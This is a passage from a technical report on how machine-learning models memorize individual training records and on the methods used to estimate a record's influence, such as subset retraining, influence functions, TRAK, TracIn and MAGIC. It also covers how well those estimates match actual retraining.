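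Because these models were new, the result also makes it less likely that the high estimates were chance findings. The affected images lost 27 points on average, consistent with the individual estimates, most of which lay between 0.15 and 0.4. But the experiment removed the whole set at once, so it does not confirm the estimate for any particular pair.

### How far the counts can be trusted

The number of pairs depends on the thresholds. CIFAR-100 has about 5 million same-class pairs, and some with a true influence slightly below 0.15 will pass by chance. Feldman and Zhang checked for this selection bias by running the search twice, with 2,000 models each time. They found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each set also appeared in the other. A pair with no influence would pass only if its estimate were off by at least six standard errors, so chance affects which borderline pairs are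 counted but can't explain why so many pairs pass. The memorization threshold seems to matter less. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) calls the value of 0.25 "rather arbitrary" but reports the same general trends at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

Near-duplicates are a more serious problem when estimating how a model will perform on new cases. They account for nearly all influences above 0.4 and are especially common in CIFAR-100. Some of the accuracy lost in the removal test was therefore an artifact of the benchmark. However, more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and the images in those pairs looked very similar but mostly came from different sets of photographs.

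The method also measures something slightly different from leave-one-out influence, because every model is trained without 30% of the data. On CIFAR-100 this lowered test accuracy from about 76% to 72.3%. Training on subsets can also make a single example look more important than it is. Suppose the full training set contains two near-identical photographs of a rare lesion, and a model diagnoses the lesion correctly 95% of the time if it was trained on either photograph and 5% of the time if it was trained on neither. Each photograph's leave-one-out influence is zero, because the other remains in the training set. But when a random subset lacks one photograph, it also lacks the other about 30% of the time, so the subset method would give each an influence of about 0.27, well above the threshold. This is a drawback for someone who wants the exact effect of one record, but it reveals a dependence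 on the pair that leave-one-out retraining would miss.

Several network designs gave similar results, and the differences between designs tracked their accuracy. Which examples are influential therefore depends partly on the data and is not specific to one type of network.

To save computation, Feldman and Zhang tried training one network on all the CIFAR-100 data, keeping its internal representation of each image, and retraining only the last layer on random subsets. This was 720 times faster than full retraining, but it found only 38 training images with memorization above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for full retraining. It still produced 457 high-influence pairs, but most had no visible similarity. The rest of the network had already been trained on every image, so leaving an image out when retraining the last layer did not remove its effect. They conclude that most memorization happens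 before the last layer.

### Does removing memorized examples always hurt?

In ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had memorization of at least 0.3. Training without them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated this comparison on three text tasks. They ranked the examples with influence functions instead of training thousands of models, then retrained without the highest-ranked examples, five times for each setting. On a set of film reviews, removing the 30% of sentences with the highest memorization scores lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. The other two tasks, classifying questions by topic and judging whether one sentence follows from another, showed the same pattern.

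The highly ranked reviews were also unusual. In the most memorized negative reviews, 36% of phrases were positive, compared with 23% in negative reviews generally. In the inference task, one highly ranked example depended on knowing that an iPod is an MP3 player, and the two terms occurred together only once in the training data. These results support the claim that memorized examples are atypical and useful as a group. Zheng and Jiang did not look for individual test sentences that depended on individual training sentences, so they did not replicate the central finding about pairs.

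Other evidence suggests that not everything a network stores about its training images is useful. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training image an extra, randomly chosen label. They then trained a small added layer to predict this label from the network's internal features, which is possible only if the features distinguish individual images. On ImageNet, the layer got about 70% of the random labels right. When they penalized the network for features that allowed this, the layer's accuracy fell to chance, and the network's test accuracy on the real labels rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, however, even a small penalty lowered test accuracy.

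Becker and colleagues suggest that memorization helps when the training data has too few examples of some kinds. It may also help on CIFAR-100 because that dataset contains near-duplicates. Their measure differs from Feldman's, because a network's features can identify an image even if its predicted label doesn't depend on that image being in the training data. A network might discard irrelevant detail about a rare tumour and still learn the diagnosis from its only example. So the ImageNet result doesn't contradict the high-influence pairs, but it does show that a developer can sometimes suppress the kind of memorization Becker and colleagues measure and gain accuracy.

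### Rare items in new combinations

The search for pairs covered only images of the same class, and most of the pairs it found looked alike. One example can also affect cases that look different. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge trained networks to predict the sum of three images, each with a value from 0 to 9. Most of the images were handwritten digits. The researchers added ten unfamiliar characters, gave each a value, and put each into exactly one training input. If that input also contained a 3 and a 5, and the sum was 15, the character had to be worth 7.

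The test inputs contained two of the ten characters together, which never happened in training. Networks that processed the three images separately before combining the results had low test losses, between 0.14 and 0.18. A strong penalty on large weights prevented memorization and raised these losses to between 0.64 and 2.87, although training loss stayed below 0.06. A network that mixed the three images from its first layer had a test loss of about 23 with or without the penalty, despite fitting its training data well. Memorizing a rare example therefore helps with new combinations only if the network's design lets it reuse what it has learned.

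The study also includes a proof for linear models, which add up the contributions of separate features. If most training examples contain at most one rare feature, subtracting the contributions of the common features from the label leaves the contribution of the rare one. For a test case that combines *t* features, each seen once in training, the error is roughly *t* times the variance of the noise in the labels.

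A patient with two rare findings might therefore receive a correct diagnosis that depends on two earlier patients, neither of whom had both. A search for similar records could easily miss them. But the experiment is only a small demonstration, and its test inputs reused the same ten character images, so it did not test whether networks would recognize a new drawing of a character. The weight penalty may also have harmed the networks in ways unrelated to memorization.

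### Counterfactual memorization in language models

Zhang and colleagues adapted the subset method to text to measure what they call counterfactual memorization. This is the average accuracy with which models predict a document's words when the document was in their training data, minus the average accuracy when it was not. For each of three collections of about 2 million documents, they trained 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of the documents, so each document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of about 300. Rankings of the documents by this measure agreed closely between separate groups of only 96 models.

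The most memorized documents were often odd in form, such as tables, texts in capital letters or texts that mixed languages, followed by reports of specific events. High memorization did not always lead to high influence on other texts. Above a memorization of 0.4, a document's largest influence on any validation text (a text kept out of training) dropped sharply, probably because many of these documents were low quality and contained little that would help with other texts.

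The strongest influence among the published examples, 0.38, was between two copies of one news article at slightly different web addresses. The influence was 0.12 between two almost identical reports about a papal memoir and 0.07 between reworded accounts of the same ice hockey match. Pairs below 0.02 had no noticeable relationship. These results support the long-tail explanation less strongly than the image results do, because most of the strong effects come from copied text. The models were also small, with about 112 million parameters, and went through their data 60 times, which increased memorization. Zhang and colleagues suspect that more capable models would show strong influence between documents that share information but no wording.

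Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, used a larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters, but a much smaller data set. They further trained an already trained model 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. A thousand of the records were unique. The other 500 consisted of 100 questions, each with five answers that were identical or differed by a word or so. They measured influence as the reduction in loss.

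| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Average influence of a record on itself | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Overlap of generated answer with true answer (0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The first two rows fit the earlier finding that repetition lowers memorization but makes reproduction more likely. The last row helps distinguish dependence on one record from dependence on several. A ratio far above 1 means one record dominates, and a ratio near 1 means at least one other record matters about as much. In a further experiment with 1,000 image classifiers, one photograph had an influence of 0.668 on itself, and a near-duplicate had the same influence on it. A search based on memorization alone would have found the photograph but missed the near-duplicate.

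*TRAP* (2026) proposes a comparison that needs only two models, one trained with the text and one without. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many such pairs, but the result from a single pair is still affected by the variation between training runs described earlier.

### Deleting a fact and retraining

A fact often appears in many documents, so researchers must delete whole groups of documents to find where a model learned it. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo 2, a family of language models whose developers publish the training data and intermediate versions. They chose facts, such as the capital of France, that a model first got right at a certain point in training. They went back to an earlier version, replaced some of the documents that came next, and repeated that stretch of training.

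When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", accuracy on the chosen facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either part completely suppressed learning of those facts. This meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents, compared with 0.5% to 4.7% for joint mentions, yet accuracy on other facts hardly changed. The researchers left earlier documents in place, which may explain part of the accuracy that remained after the smaller replacement. They ran each condition five times because even exact repeats of the same training gave different results, which they attribute to noise from spreading the work over many processors.

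In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on Wikipedia, with and without the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact. The filtered data also left out sentences that mentioned only one part, unless that name was very common. On the 3,221 facts whose parts were mentioned together at least ten times, accuracy was 20.5% (about 660 facts) for the model trained on the full data and only 3.2 percentage points lower for the model trained on the filtered data.

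That small difference is the net result of larger gains and losses. The filtered model failed on 261 of the facts that the full model knew, about 40%, so it must have gained roughly 160 that the full model did not know. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the multiple-choice format, in which removing mentions of Warsaw, for instance, can lead the model to choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. But they trained only one model of each kind, so some of the gains and losses may be ordinary variation between runs. The result does not show that the full model learned any particular one of the 261 facts from the deleted sentences.

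Other deletion experiments found that models can learn from indirect evidence. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports that a model trained further on Persian text still answered many questions correctly after researchers removed all Persian sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact. Removing every sentence about the subject reduced correct answers more, while removing a similar amount of random text made almost no difference. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) identified 177 email addresses that models had begun to reproduce during a particular stage of training. When the researchers repeated that stage without any text containing the names in the addresses, the models no longer reproduced 167 of the addresses. Deleting an email address from the data but leaving the owner's name elsewhere may therefore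 not prevent a model from producing the address.

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) used software to replace the names of people, places and organizations with placeholders before training. The software missed 10–13% of the names, but the models still did little better than guessing when they answered factual questions from memory. When the prompt contained the relevant information, they did better than ordinary models of the same size, scoring 30.6% against 25.9% on one set of questions with the largest training set. This suggests that a developer can train a model to read evidence without having it memorize facts about named individuals, at least for models of up to 3 billion parameters.

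None of these experiments isolates facts stated only once, which the theory in the previous section predicts will depend on a single document. They do show that an answer can also depend on documents that don't state the fact. If an auditor deletes the obvious sources and the answer doesn't change, it may still depend on other training data.

### From a training procedure to one deployed model

Retraining experiments measure a record's influence as an average over many models, but a clinic uses only one. They can show that a given training procedure and dataset usually produce a correct diagnosis when the record is included and usually fail to when it is left out. They can't show exactly what diagnosis the clinic's own model would have produced if the same training run had been done without the record.

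The averages still limit how often a correct prediction could depend on a training example. In the invented case from the beginning, 92% of models trained with the first patient's record diagnose the second patient correctly, compared with 10% of those trained without it. At most 10% of all runs could therefore be right both with and without the record. So among the runs that are right with it, at least 82/92, or 89%, must go wrong without it, and by similar reasoning at most 98% do. If the clinic's model comes from this procedure and is right, its diagnosis very probably depended on the record. A weaker influence leaves a much wider range. Frequencies of 60% and 45%, an influence of 0.15 that would just meet the threshold for ImageNet, give a range from 25% to 92%.

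A developer who keeps the retrained models can reuse them for each new patient. The developer doesn't need to know the correct diagnosis, because they can count how often the models agree with the deployed model instead of how often they are right. They can also detect strong dependence on a single record with hundreds of models rather than thousands. With 200 models trained on random 70% subsets, the standard error of each influence estimate is at most about 0.08, so an influence of 0.82 would stand out even among 50,000 candidate records, although an influence of 0.15 would not.

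Retraining can measure a record's influence only if the developer can repeat every stage of training that might have used the record. A hospital that adapts a vendor's model to its own patients can leave out its own records and retrain, but it usually can't repeat the vendor's training. If the vendor's data also contained the first patient's photograph, the hospital could delete its own copy, retrain hundreds of times and find no influence, even though the diagnosis still depended on that photograph.

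## How influence is estimated without retraining

A developer can estimate a record's influence from a single trained model, without training hundreds of others. The usual tool is the influence function, which uses calculus to estimate how the model would change if one example counted slightly less in training. The estimate is exact only for infinitely small changes, so it only approximates the effect of removing an example entirely. The error is small when many records support a prediction but large when only one does, which makes the method much less reliable for rare cases. Most newer methods make the calculation practical for large networks, and some replace it.

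### Reweighting one example

Training looks for the weights θ that minimize the average loss *R* over the *n* training examples. Removing example *z<sub>i</sub>* changes this average abruptly, so the derivation changes it gradually instead:

1. Let the example count slightly more, by adding ε times its loss *L* to the average, where ε is a tiny number. The best weights move from θ̂ to a nearby point.
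2. At the lowest point of a smooth function the slope is zero. At the new point, the slope of *R* must therefore cancel the slope of the added term, which is ε∇*L*(*z<sub>i</sub>*).
3. Because the move is tiny, the slope of *R* at the new point is roughly its curvature *H* times the distance moved.
4. Dividing by the curvature gives the move, −ε*H*<sup>−1</sup>∇*L*(*z<sub>i</sub>*).
5. Removing the example means setting ε to −1/*n*. Multiplying the resulting move by the gradient of a test output *f* gives the change in that output.

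With the sign convention used so far (the output with the example minus the output without it), the estimate is

$$\mathrm{infl}(i,f)\;\approx\;-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$$

The last factor, the gradient of the example's loss, gives the direction and strength of the example's pull on the weights. It is close to zero if the model already fits the example almost perfectly. The middle factor is the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that measures how steeply the training loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. The inverse is large in directions that the training data barely constrain, so even a weak pull in those directions moves the weights far. The first factor measures how sensitive the test output is to that movement. The output has to change smoothly with the weights, so *f* is usually a predicted probability,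 a score or a loss. Feldman's measure, whether the answer is right, has no useful gradient because it jumps from one value to another.

The idea comes from statistics. Jaeckel described the infinitesimal jackknife in 1972, and Hampel's *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) presented a closely related method that treated influence as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) measured how far a fitted regression moves when one observation is deleted. Much of this early work used tiny data sets, in one case 24 observations. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted the method to modern machine learning.

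"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" shows why the Hessian matters, using a simple classifier trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. The paper calculates which training images helped the classifier recognize a particular 7. Without the Hessian, the formula rated every training 7 as helpful and every 1 as harmful. With it, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful.

In another example, a model trained on about 20,000 records predicted whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. Koh and Liang deleted the records of 20 children who had not been readmitted, leaving only four children, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test data. The cause was hard to see from the model's coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. But the influence function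 showed that, for one misclassified child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

A variant of the formula shows how to alter a training example so that a test prediction changes. Koh and Liang used it on a network that distinguished dogs from fish, retraining only the last layer. For each of the 591 test photographs the network had classified correctly, they made a separate change to one of the 1,800 training photographs, too slight for a person to notice. The change reversed the network's answer for 335 of the 591.

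### The exact answer in linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, using the weights that minimize the squared errors. For this model, a formula gives the exact effect of removing an example, so researchers can check the influence function without refitting the model.

The effect depends on two quantities. The residual *e* is the recorded value minus the prediction. The leverage *h* (not the trained model *h* in earlier formulas) is the rate at which the prediction for an example changes when its own recorded value changes. Leverage lies between 0 and 1. It depends only on the inputs, not the recorded values (*Outliers and Influential Points*, Carnegie Mellon University, 2015). It is highest for examples whose inputs are far from the average, especially in directions where the other examples vary little.

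For the prediction at the example's own point, the two answers are

$$\text{estimated change}=h\,e\qquad\qquad\text{true change}=\frac{h\,e}{1-h}$$

The influence function therefore understates the effect of removing an example by a factor of 1/(1−*h*), both on the example's own prediction and on every other prediction. At a leverage of 0.01 the estimate is 99% of the true change, at 0.5 it is half, and at 0.9 it is a tenth. With leverage 0.9 and residual 0.5, the estimated change is 0.45 and the true change is 4.5.

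A hypothetical model with a single coefficient shows where the missing factor comes from. The coefficient applies only to patients with a rare tumour, and one training patient has it, with a recorded value of 5. A mild penalty on large coefficients shrinks the coefficient to 4.5, leaving a residual of 0.5. The penalty contributes 1/9 to the curvature of the loss and the patient contributes 1, for a total of 10/9. The influence function divides the residual by this total and estimates that removing the patient would lower the coefficient by 0.45. But removing the patient also removes nine-tenths of the curvature. Dividing by the remaining 1/9 gives 4.5, the correct change, because the coefficient falls to zero without the patient.

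The approximation is worst when one example dominates. It treats the curvature of the loss as fixed, although most of that curvature may come from the example being removed. The example's gradient can also be misleading. A model that has memorized its only example of a tumour fits that example closely, so the gradient is small even though the prediction depends heavily on the example.

Cook similarly pointed out that a search for badly fitted observations can miss influential ones. He described four observations with residuals of about 0.3, 0.9, 2.1 and 4.5 and leverages of 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, respectively. Deleting any one of them would move the fitted regression equally far, but a search for large residuals would pick out the last and miss the first.

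The influence function also underestimates the effect of removing near-duplicates, especially when none remain. If two training patients had the same rare tumour and the same recorded value of 5, the coefficient would be 4.74. Removing one patient would lower it by 0.24, and removing both would lower it by 4.74, to zero. The influence function predicts falls of only 0.12 and 0.25. Koh, Ang and colleagues derived the general correction for removing *k* identical copies in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. It replaces *h* with *kh* in the factor above, and it is large when few similar examples remain.

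A more accurate method, called a Newton step, recalculates the curvature without the example and then divides by the new curvature. It is exact for least-squares regression but rarely used at scale, because every new set of removed examples needs its own inverse (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*). For single examples, a shortcut is to multiply each estimate by 1/(1−*h*), which adds almost no computation in linear and logistic regression (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025, *Rescaled Influence Functions*). In logistic regression, which predicts probabilities, even the corrected estimate is approximate because the curvature changes with the coefficients.

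The correction matters more for larger models. In ordinary regression the leverages add up to the number of coefficients, so with 100 coefficients and 20,000 patients the average leverage is 0.005. As the number of coefficients approaches the number of patients, the average approaches 1. Neural networks often have more weights than training examples. Penalizing large weights reduces the problem, but no equally simple correction exists for a whole network.

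### Approximating the curvature

A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which would take up about 4 terabytes. Koh and Liang avoided building it by approximating *H*<sup>−1</sup>∇*f* with repeated multiplications, each of which multiplies the Hessian of one example's loss by a vector and takes about as long as computing a gradient. They do this once for each test case, then multiply the result by the gradient of each training example.

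The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss, which rarely happens in a neural network. The loss may even curve downwards in some directions, which makes the calculation fail. Damping, the standard remedy, adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. The damped formula describes how the finished weights would change if the example counted less and the weights were held near their current values. This is a slightly different question from what a new training run would produce.

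Damping can hide the effect of a rare example. Suppose only one of 50,000 examples constrains a direction in parameter space, so that the average curvature there is 1/50,000. A damping constant of 0.01, the value Koh and Liang used for a small network, would raise the curvature about 500-fold and shrink the estimated influence by the same factor.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) makes the Hessian manageable by treating each layer separately. Within a layer, the gradient for each weight is the product of an input value and an error signal at an output, and K-FAC assumes that the inputs and error signals vary independently. It can then store one matrix for the inputs and one for the error signals, and invert them separately. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two matrices hold 2 million numbers in all, compared with a trillion in the layer's full Hessian.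 The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, keeps K-FAC's main directions but remeasures the curvature along each one.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first to use EK-FAC for this purpose, and applied it to language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. *Usable XAI* (2024) used it on models with up to 13 billion parameters. As in Koh and Liang's method, the curvature calculation for a test case is done once and reused for every training example. The largest one-time computation is fitting the matrices. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025), fitting took 1.2 hours for a language model with about 1.6 million analysed parameters, and scoring then took under 4 seconds.

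### Compressing the gradients

EK-FAC still needs a gradient from every training example, and each gradient has as many entries as the model has weights. Storing these gradients for a billion weights and a million examples would take about 4 petabytes, and recomputing them for each new batch of test cases is slow. TRAK, TrackStar and LoRIF store compressed gradients instead.

They compress by random projection, which replaces a long list of numbers with a much shorter list of random combinations. Products between gradients stay roughly the same, and the influence formula needs only such products. The compressed gradients also supply an approximate Hessian. If *G* is the table of all compressed training gradients and λ the damping constant, the basic score is

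$$g_{\text{test}}^{\top}\left(G^{\top}G+\lambda I\right)^{-1}g_{\text{train}}$$

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) breaks TRAK into three steps. TRAK first replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained weights, so that the gradients serve as features in a regression. It then compresses the gradients, and finally applies a leave-one-out formula for regression-type models. The full formula divides by a term like 1−*h*, but TRAK's developers dropped this term because it made little difference to their results. Dropping it may be harmless for most examples, but the correction matters most for a dominant one.

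TRAK also averages over several trained models, which brings its scores closer to influence as defined here, an average over training runs. It shrinks the scores on the assumption that only a few examples matter for any one prediction.

TrackStar, designed for language models, compresses each layer's gradient separately along the layer's inputs and outputs, which requires much smaller projection matrices. It also scales all the compressed gradients to the same length so that examples with unusually large gradients don't top every list. The resulting scores are useful for ranking examples but no longer estimate how much a prediction would change. An auditor could use them to find the best candidate for a decisive record, but not to determine whether that record was decisive.

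Compressing gradients into fewer numbers makes the influence estimates worse. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to compress them less. In a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, reducing each side to a quarter leaves a grid of 192 by 768 numbers, or about 147,000 per example. LoRIF approximates this grid by the product of one column and one row, which takes only 960 numbers to store. It also keeps only the main directions of the curvature matrix, which would otherwise need over 80 gigabytes for this layer alone.

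In one test with 233,000 training examples and 1,000 test cases, an earlier compression method called LoGRA took 211 seconds, 96% of it spent loading stored gradients. Storing each grid as a column and a row cut the time to 11 seconds, and simplifying the curvature cut it to 7. Li and colleagues also applied LoRIF to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Building the index still requires computing every training gradient once, but the index can then be reused for any number of test cases.

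### Following the training run

Influence functions use only the finished model. TracIn instead adds up what happened during training. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from the effect of a single training step. If step *t* uses example *z<sub>i</sub>* with learning rate η<sub>*t*</sub>, the loss on a test case falls by approximately

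$$\eta_t\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_t)$$

The product is positive if the training example and the test case would change the weights in similar directions. TracIn adds these products over all the steps that used the example. Since few developers save the weights after every step, the practical version adds them over a handful of saved checkpoints. This version needs no Hessian, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

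The checkpoint version does have one advantage. As *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out, it gives two identical photographs the same score, which is closer to the average over many runs. The step-by-step version almost certainly gives them different scores, because they usually come up at different steps.

GradDot, the variant that needs the least computation, simply measures gradient similarity at the last checkpoint. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) cites evidence that large gradients lead such methods to overestimate the influence of some outliers. GradDot can also underestimate the influence of a memorized example, which may have almost no gradient left by the end of training. Checkpoints from when the model was learning the example would be more informative.

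TracIn measures how much an example changed the test loss during training, which can differ from the effect of removing the example and retraining. If two near-identical photographs each lowered the test loss, both get positive scores, even if removing either one alone would change nothing.

To find out what would have happened without the example, a method also has to follow how later steps preserve or undo its effect. For plain gradient descent, and leaving out a constant for the batch size, the effect on the final weights of counting an example slightly more is

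$$\frac{d\theta_T}{d\varepsilon}=-\sum_{t}\eta_t\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta_t)$$

The sum covers the steps that used the example, and *H<sub>s</sub>* is the curvature of the loss at step *s*. Each bracket shows how much of an earlier shift in the weights remains after one later step. TracIn leaves the brackets out. If the curvature stayed constant and training ran for long enough, the sum would give the ordinary influence function.

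SOURCE approximates this calculation, which Li and colleagues call unrolling. It divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. It needs a few checkpoints and a curvature estimate for each segment, often from EK-FAC. It suits models whose training stopped early or went through several stages, where the assumption of a single lowest point is least realistic.

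MAGIC calculates the derivative exactly, by replaying the training run and working backwards through its steps. One backward pass covers all training examples but only one test output, and it takes at least as much computation as training the model once. The run must be exactly repeatable, with the same starting weights and order of examples. Nadkarni and colleagues could not achieve this with the OLMo 2 language models. If tiny early changes make runs diverge, as in the experiments by Kwok and colleagues, even an exact derivative may only predict the effect of changes much smaller than removing an example.

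Even an exact derivative extrapolates from a small change to a complete removal. In the regression example with leverage 0.9, it would estimate a change of 0.45 if training had converged, but the true change would be 4.5.

### Fitting the effects of random subsets

Datamodels estimate influence without using gradients. A developer trains many models on random subsets of the data, as Feldman and Zhang did, and fits a regression that predicts each model's output for a test case from the list of included examples. Each example's coefficient estimates the average effect of adding it to a random subset. The developer needs the training data and the ability to train models, but doesn't need to look inside them.

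The regression assumes that the effects of separate examples add up, which is false for near-duplicates. In the earlier example of two photographs of a rare lesion, either of which was enough for a correct diagnosis, each would get a coefficient of about 0.27. The predicted drop in accuracy from removing both would therefore be 54 percentage points, but the true drop is 90.

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) tries to get the same kind of information without training a model for each subset. It keeps the original language model fixed and learns a small adjustment, called a steering operator, for every subset. Each operator takes the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) as input and shifts the model's output. Training rewards an operator for improving predictions on the examples in its subset and penalizes it for changing predictions on unrelated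 examples. A third term in the training objective encourages the effects of different subsets to add up.

For a new test case, STRIDE applies all the operators and records how much each one changes the prediction. It then looks for a small set of training examples that could explain the pattern of changes. Laboratories use the same principle when they mix blood samples from many people, which lets them identify a few infected people with far fewer tests than one per person. The largest experiment used only 1,000 subsets for about 11.4 million training examples. If about 50 examples matter for a prediction, the theory requires on the order of 600 subsets.

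This assumption suits predictions that depend on one or two records better than predictions supported by thousands of similar moles. A greater concern is that the operators only imitate retraining. Dagli and colleagues say the operators are fitted to the responses of retrained models, but the training procedure they describe uses none. Each operator learns to improve predictions on its own subset of records, so its effect on a new patient may differ from that of training on those records.

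### What each method needs

| Method | Question it answers | Main cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function, including K-FAC and EK-FAC | How would the finished weights respond if the example counted slightly less? | Curvature, plus a gradient for every training example | Final weights, training data |
| GradDot | Do the example and the test case pull the final weights the same way? | A gradient for every training example | Final weights, training data |
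| TracIn | How much did training on the example lower the test loss? | Gradients at every checkpoint used | Checkpoints, learning rates, training data |
| TRAK | What would removal do to a linear approximation of the model? | Several trained models, compressed gradients | Final weights of each model, training data |
| TrackStar | Which examples rank highest, whatever the size of their gradients? | One pass over the data, then storage | Final weights, training data |
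| LoRIF | The same as an influence function, with compressed gradients | One pass over the data, then less storage | Final weights, training data |
| SOURCE | How would a small reweighting have changed the training run, approximately? | Gradients and curvature for each segment | Checkpoints, training settings, training data |
| MAGIC | How would a small reweighting have changed this exact run? | At least one training run per test output | Everything needed to repeat the run |
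| Datamodels | What does adding the example to a random subset do on average? | Many training runs | Training data, ability to train |
| STRIDE | The same, with simulated subsets | Training the operators once | Final weights, activations, training data |

All of these methods require the training examples, so a hospital can't use them to search a vendor's records, as with retraining. The vendor could, but only if it kept the necessary files. With the final weights and the training data, it can still compute compressed gradients years later. TracIn and SOURCE also require checkpoints saved during training. Without them, the vendor would have to train the model again, and the new run might not reproduce the model that made the diagnosis.

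## How well the estimates match real retraining

The attribution method MAGIC predicts almost perfectly how an image classifier's outputs change when a developer removes a random 1% of the training data. The evidence is much weaker for removing a single example, the relevant case when a diagnosis depends on one patient's record. In a recent test of two other methods, the estimated and measured effects of single removals had a rank correlation of only about 0.4.

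### How researchers grade an estimate

The most direct test is to remove one example, retrain, and compare the change with the estimate. Because retraining takes a lot of compute, samples have been small. Nguyen and colleagues note that Koh and Liang reported results for one test case, and that a later study used ten. Some researchers continue training from the finished weights instead of starting again. This is an easier test to pass because it is closer to what an influence function calculates.

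A more common measure is the linear datamodeling score, which tests predictions about many examples at once:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output for one test case.
3. Predict each output by adding up the estimated effects of the examples in the subset.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, and average it over test cases.

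A rank correlation of 1 means that the two lists are in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

Researchers also remove the highest-ranked examples as a group and retrain, to see whether the output changes more than when they remove other examples. For very large models, they sometimes take one extra training step on the highest-ranked examples instead and check whether the output becomes more probable. This avoids retraining but doesn't show what the model would have done without those examples.

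In retrieval tests, researchers already know which training examples state a fact or have wrong labels, and they count how many of these a method ranks near the top. However, a document that states a fact may have almost no influence if many others state it too.

### How a good score can hide a missed record

Suppose a diagnosis depends on one record out of 50,000, and a researcher tests a method by retraining on 100 subsets that each leave out a random 1% of the records. On average, only one subset lacks the decisive record, and in 37% of such experiments every subset includes it. A method could therefore give this record a score of zero and still do very well on the test. If one subset lacks the record, and the method ranks that subset in the middle instead of last but orders the others perfectly, the rank correlation is 0.985.

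Subsets that leave out half the data would expose the mistake for this patient, because about half of them would lack the record. But published scores are averages over test cases. In Feldman and Zhang's ImageNet experiment, only 2.92% of test images were in a high-influence pair, so a method could fail on all of those images and its average score would barely change.

Removing many examples also makes the effect easier to detect. If the effects of 500 examples are independent, their total varies about 22 times (the square root of 500) as much as the effect of one, so it stands out more clearly from the variation between training runs.

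Finally, a rank correlation ignores the size of the effects. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) compared predicted with actual losses and found that the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were of the wrong order of magnitude. These methods may rank records usefully, but we can't tell from their raw scores whether removing a record would change a diagnosis.

### Errors in the approximation

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) found that in deep networks, influence functions ranked training examples very differently than retraining did, and that how well the two agreed depended heavily on the training settings. In *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found that the estimates matched retraining well for linear regression but not for a simple neural network.

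Bae and colleagues also showed that, in a neural network, the formula approximates an adjustment to the trained model that raises its loss on one example while keeping its weights and its outputs on the training data close to their current values. A model adjusted this way to partly unlearn a diagnosis may differ from one trained without that record.

*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) examines five assumptions behind these methods and concludes that four can be repaired or avoided. For instance, the usual derivation requires a loss with a single lowest point, but the paper proves that the formula still describes a nearby solution without this condition. However, retraining may not lead to that solution. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also derived influence functions without requiring a single lowest point.

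The assumption they could not repair is that a small change to the data leads to a proportionally small change in the final weights. If ε is the change in an example's weight in the loss, they proved that after *T* training steps

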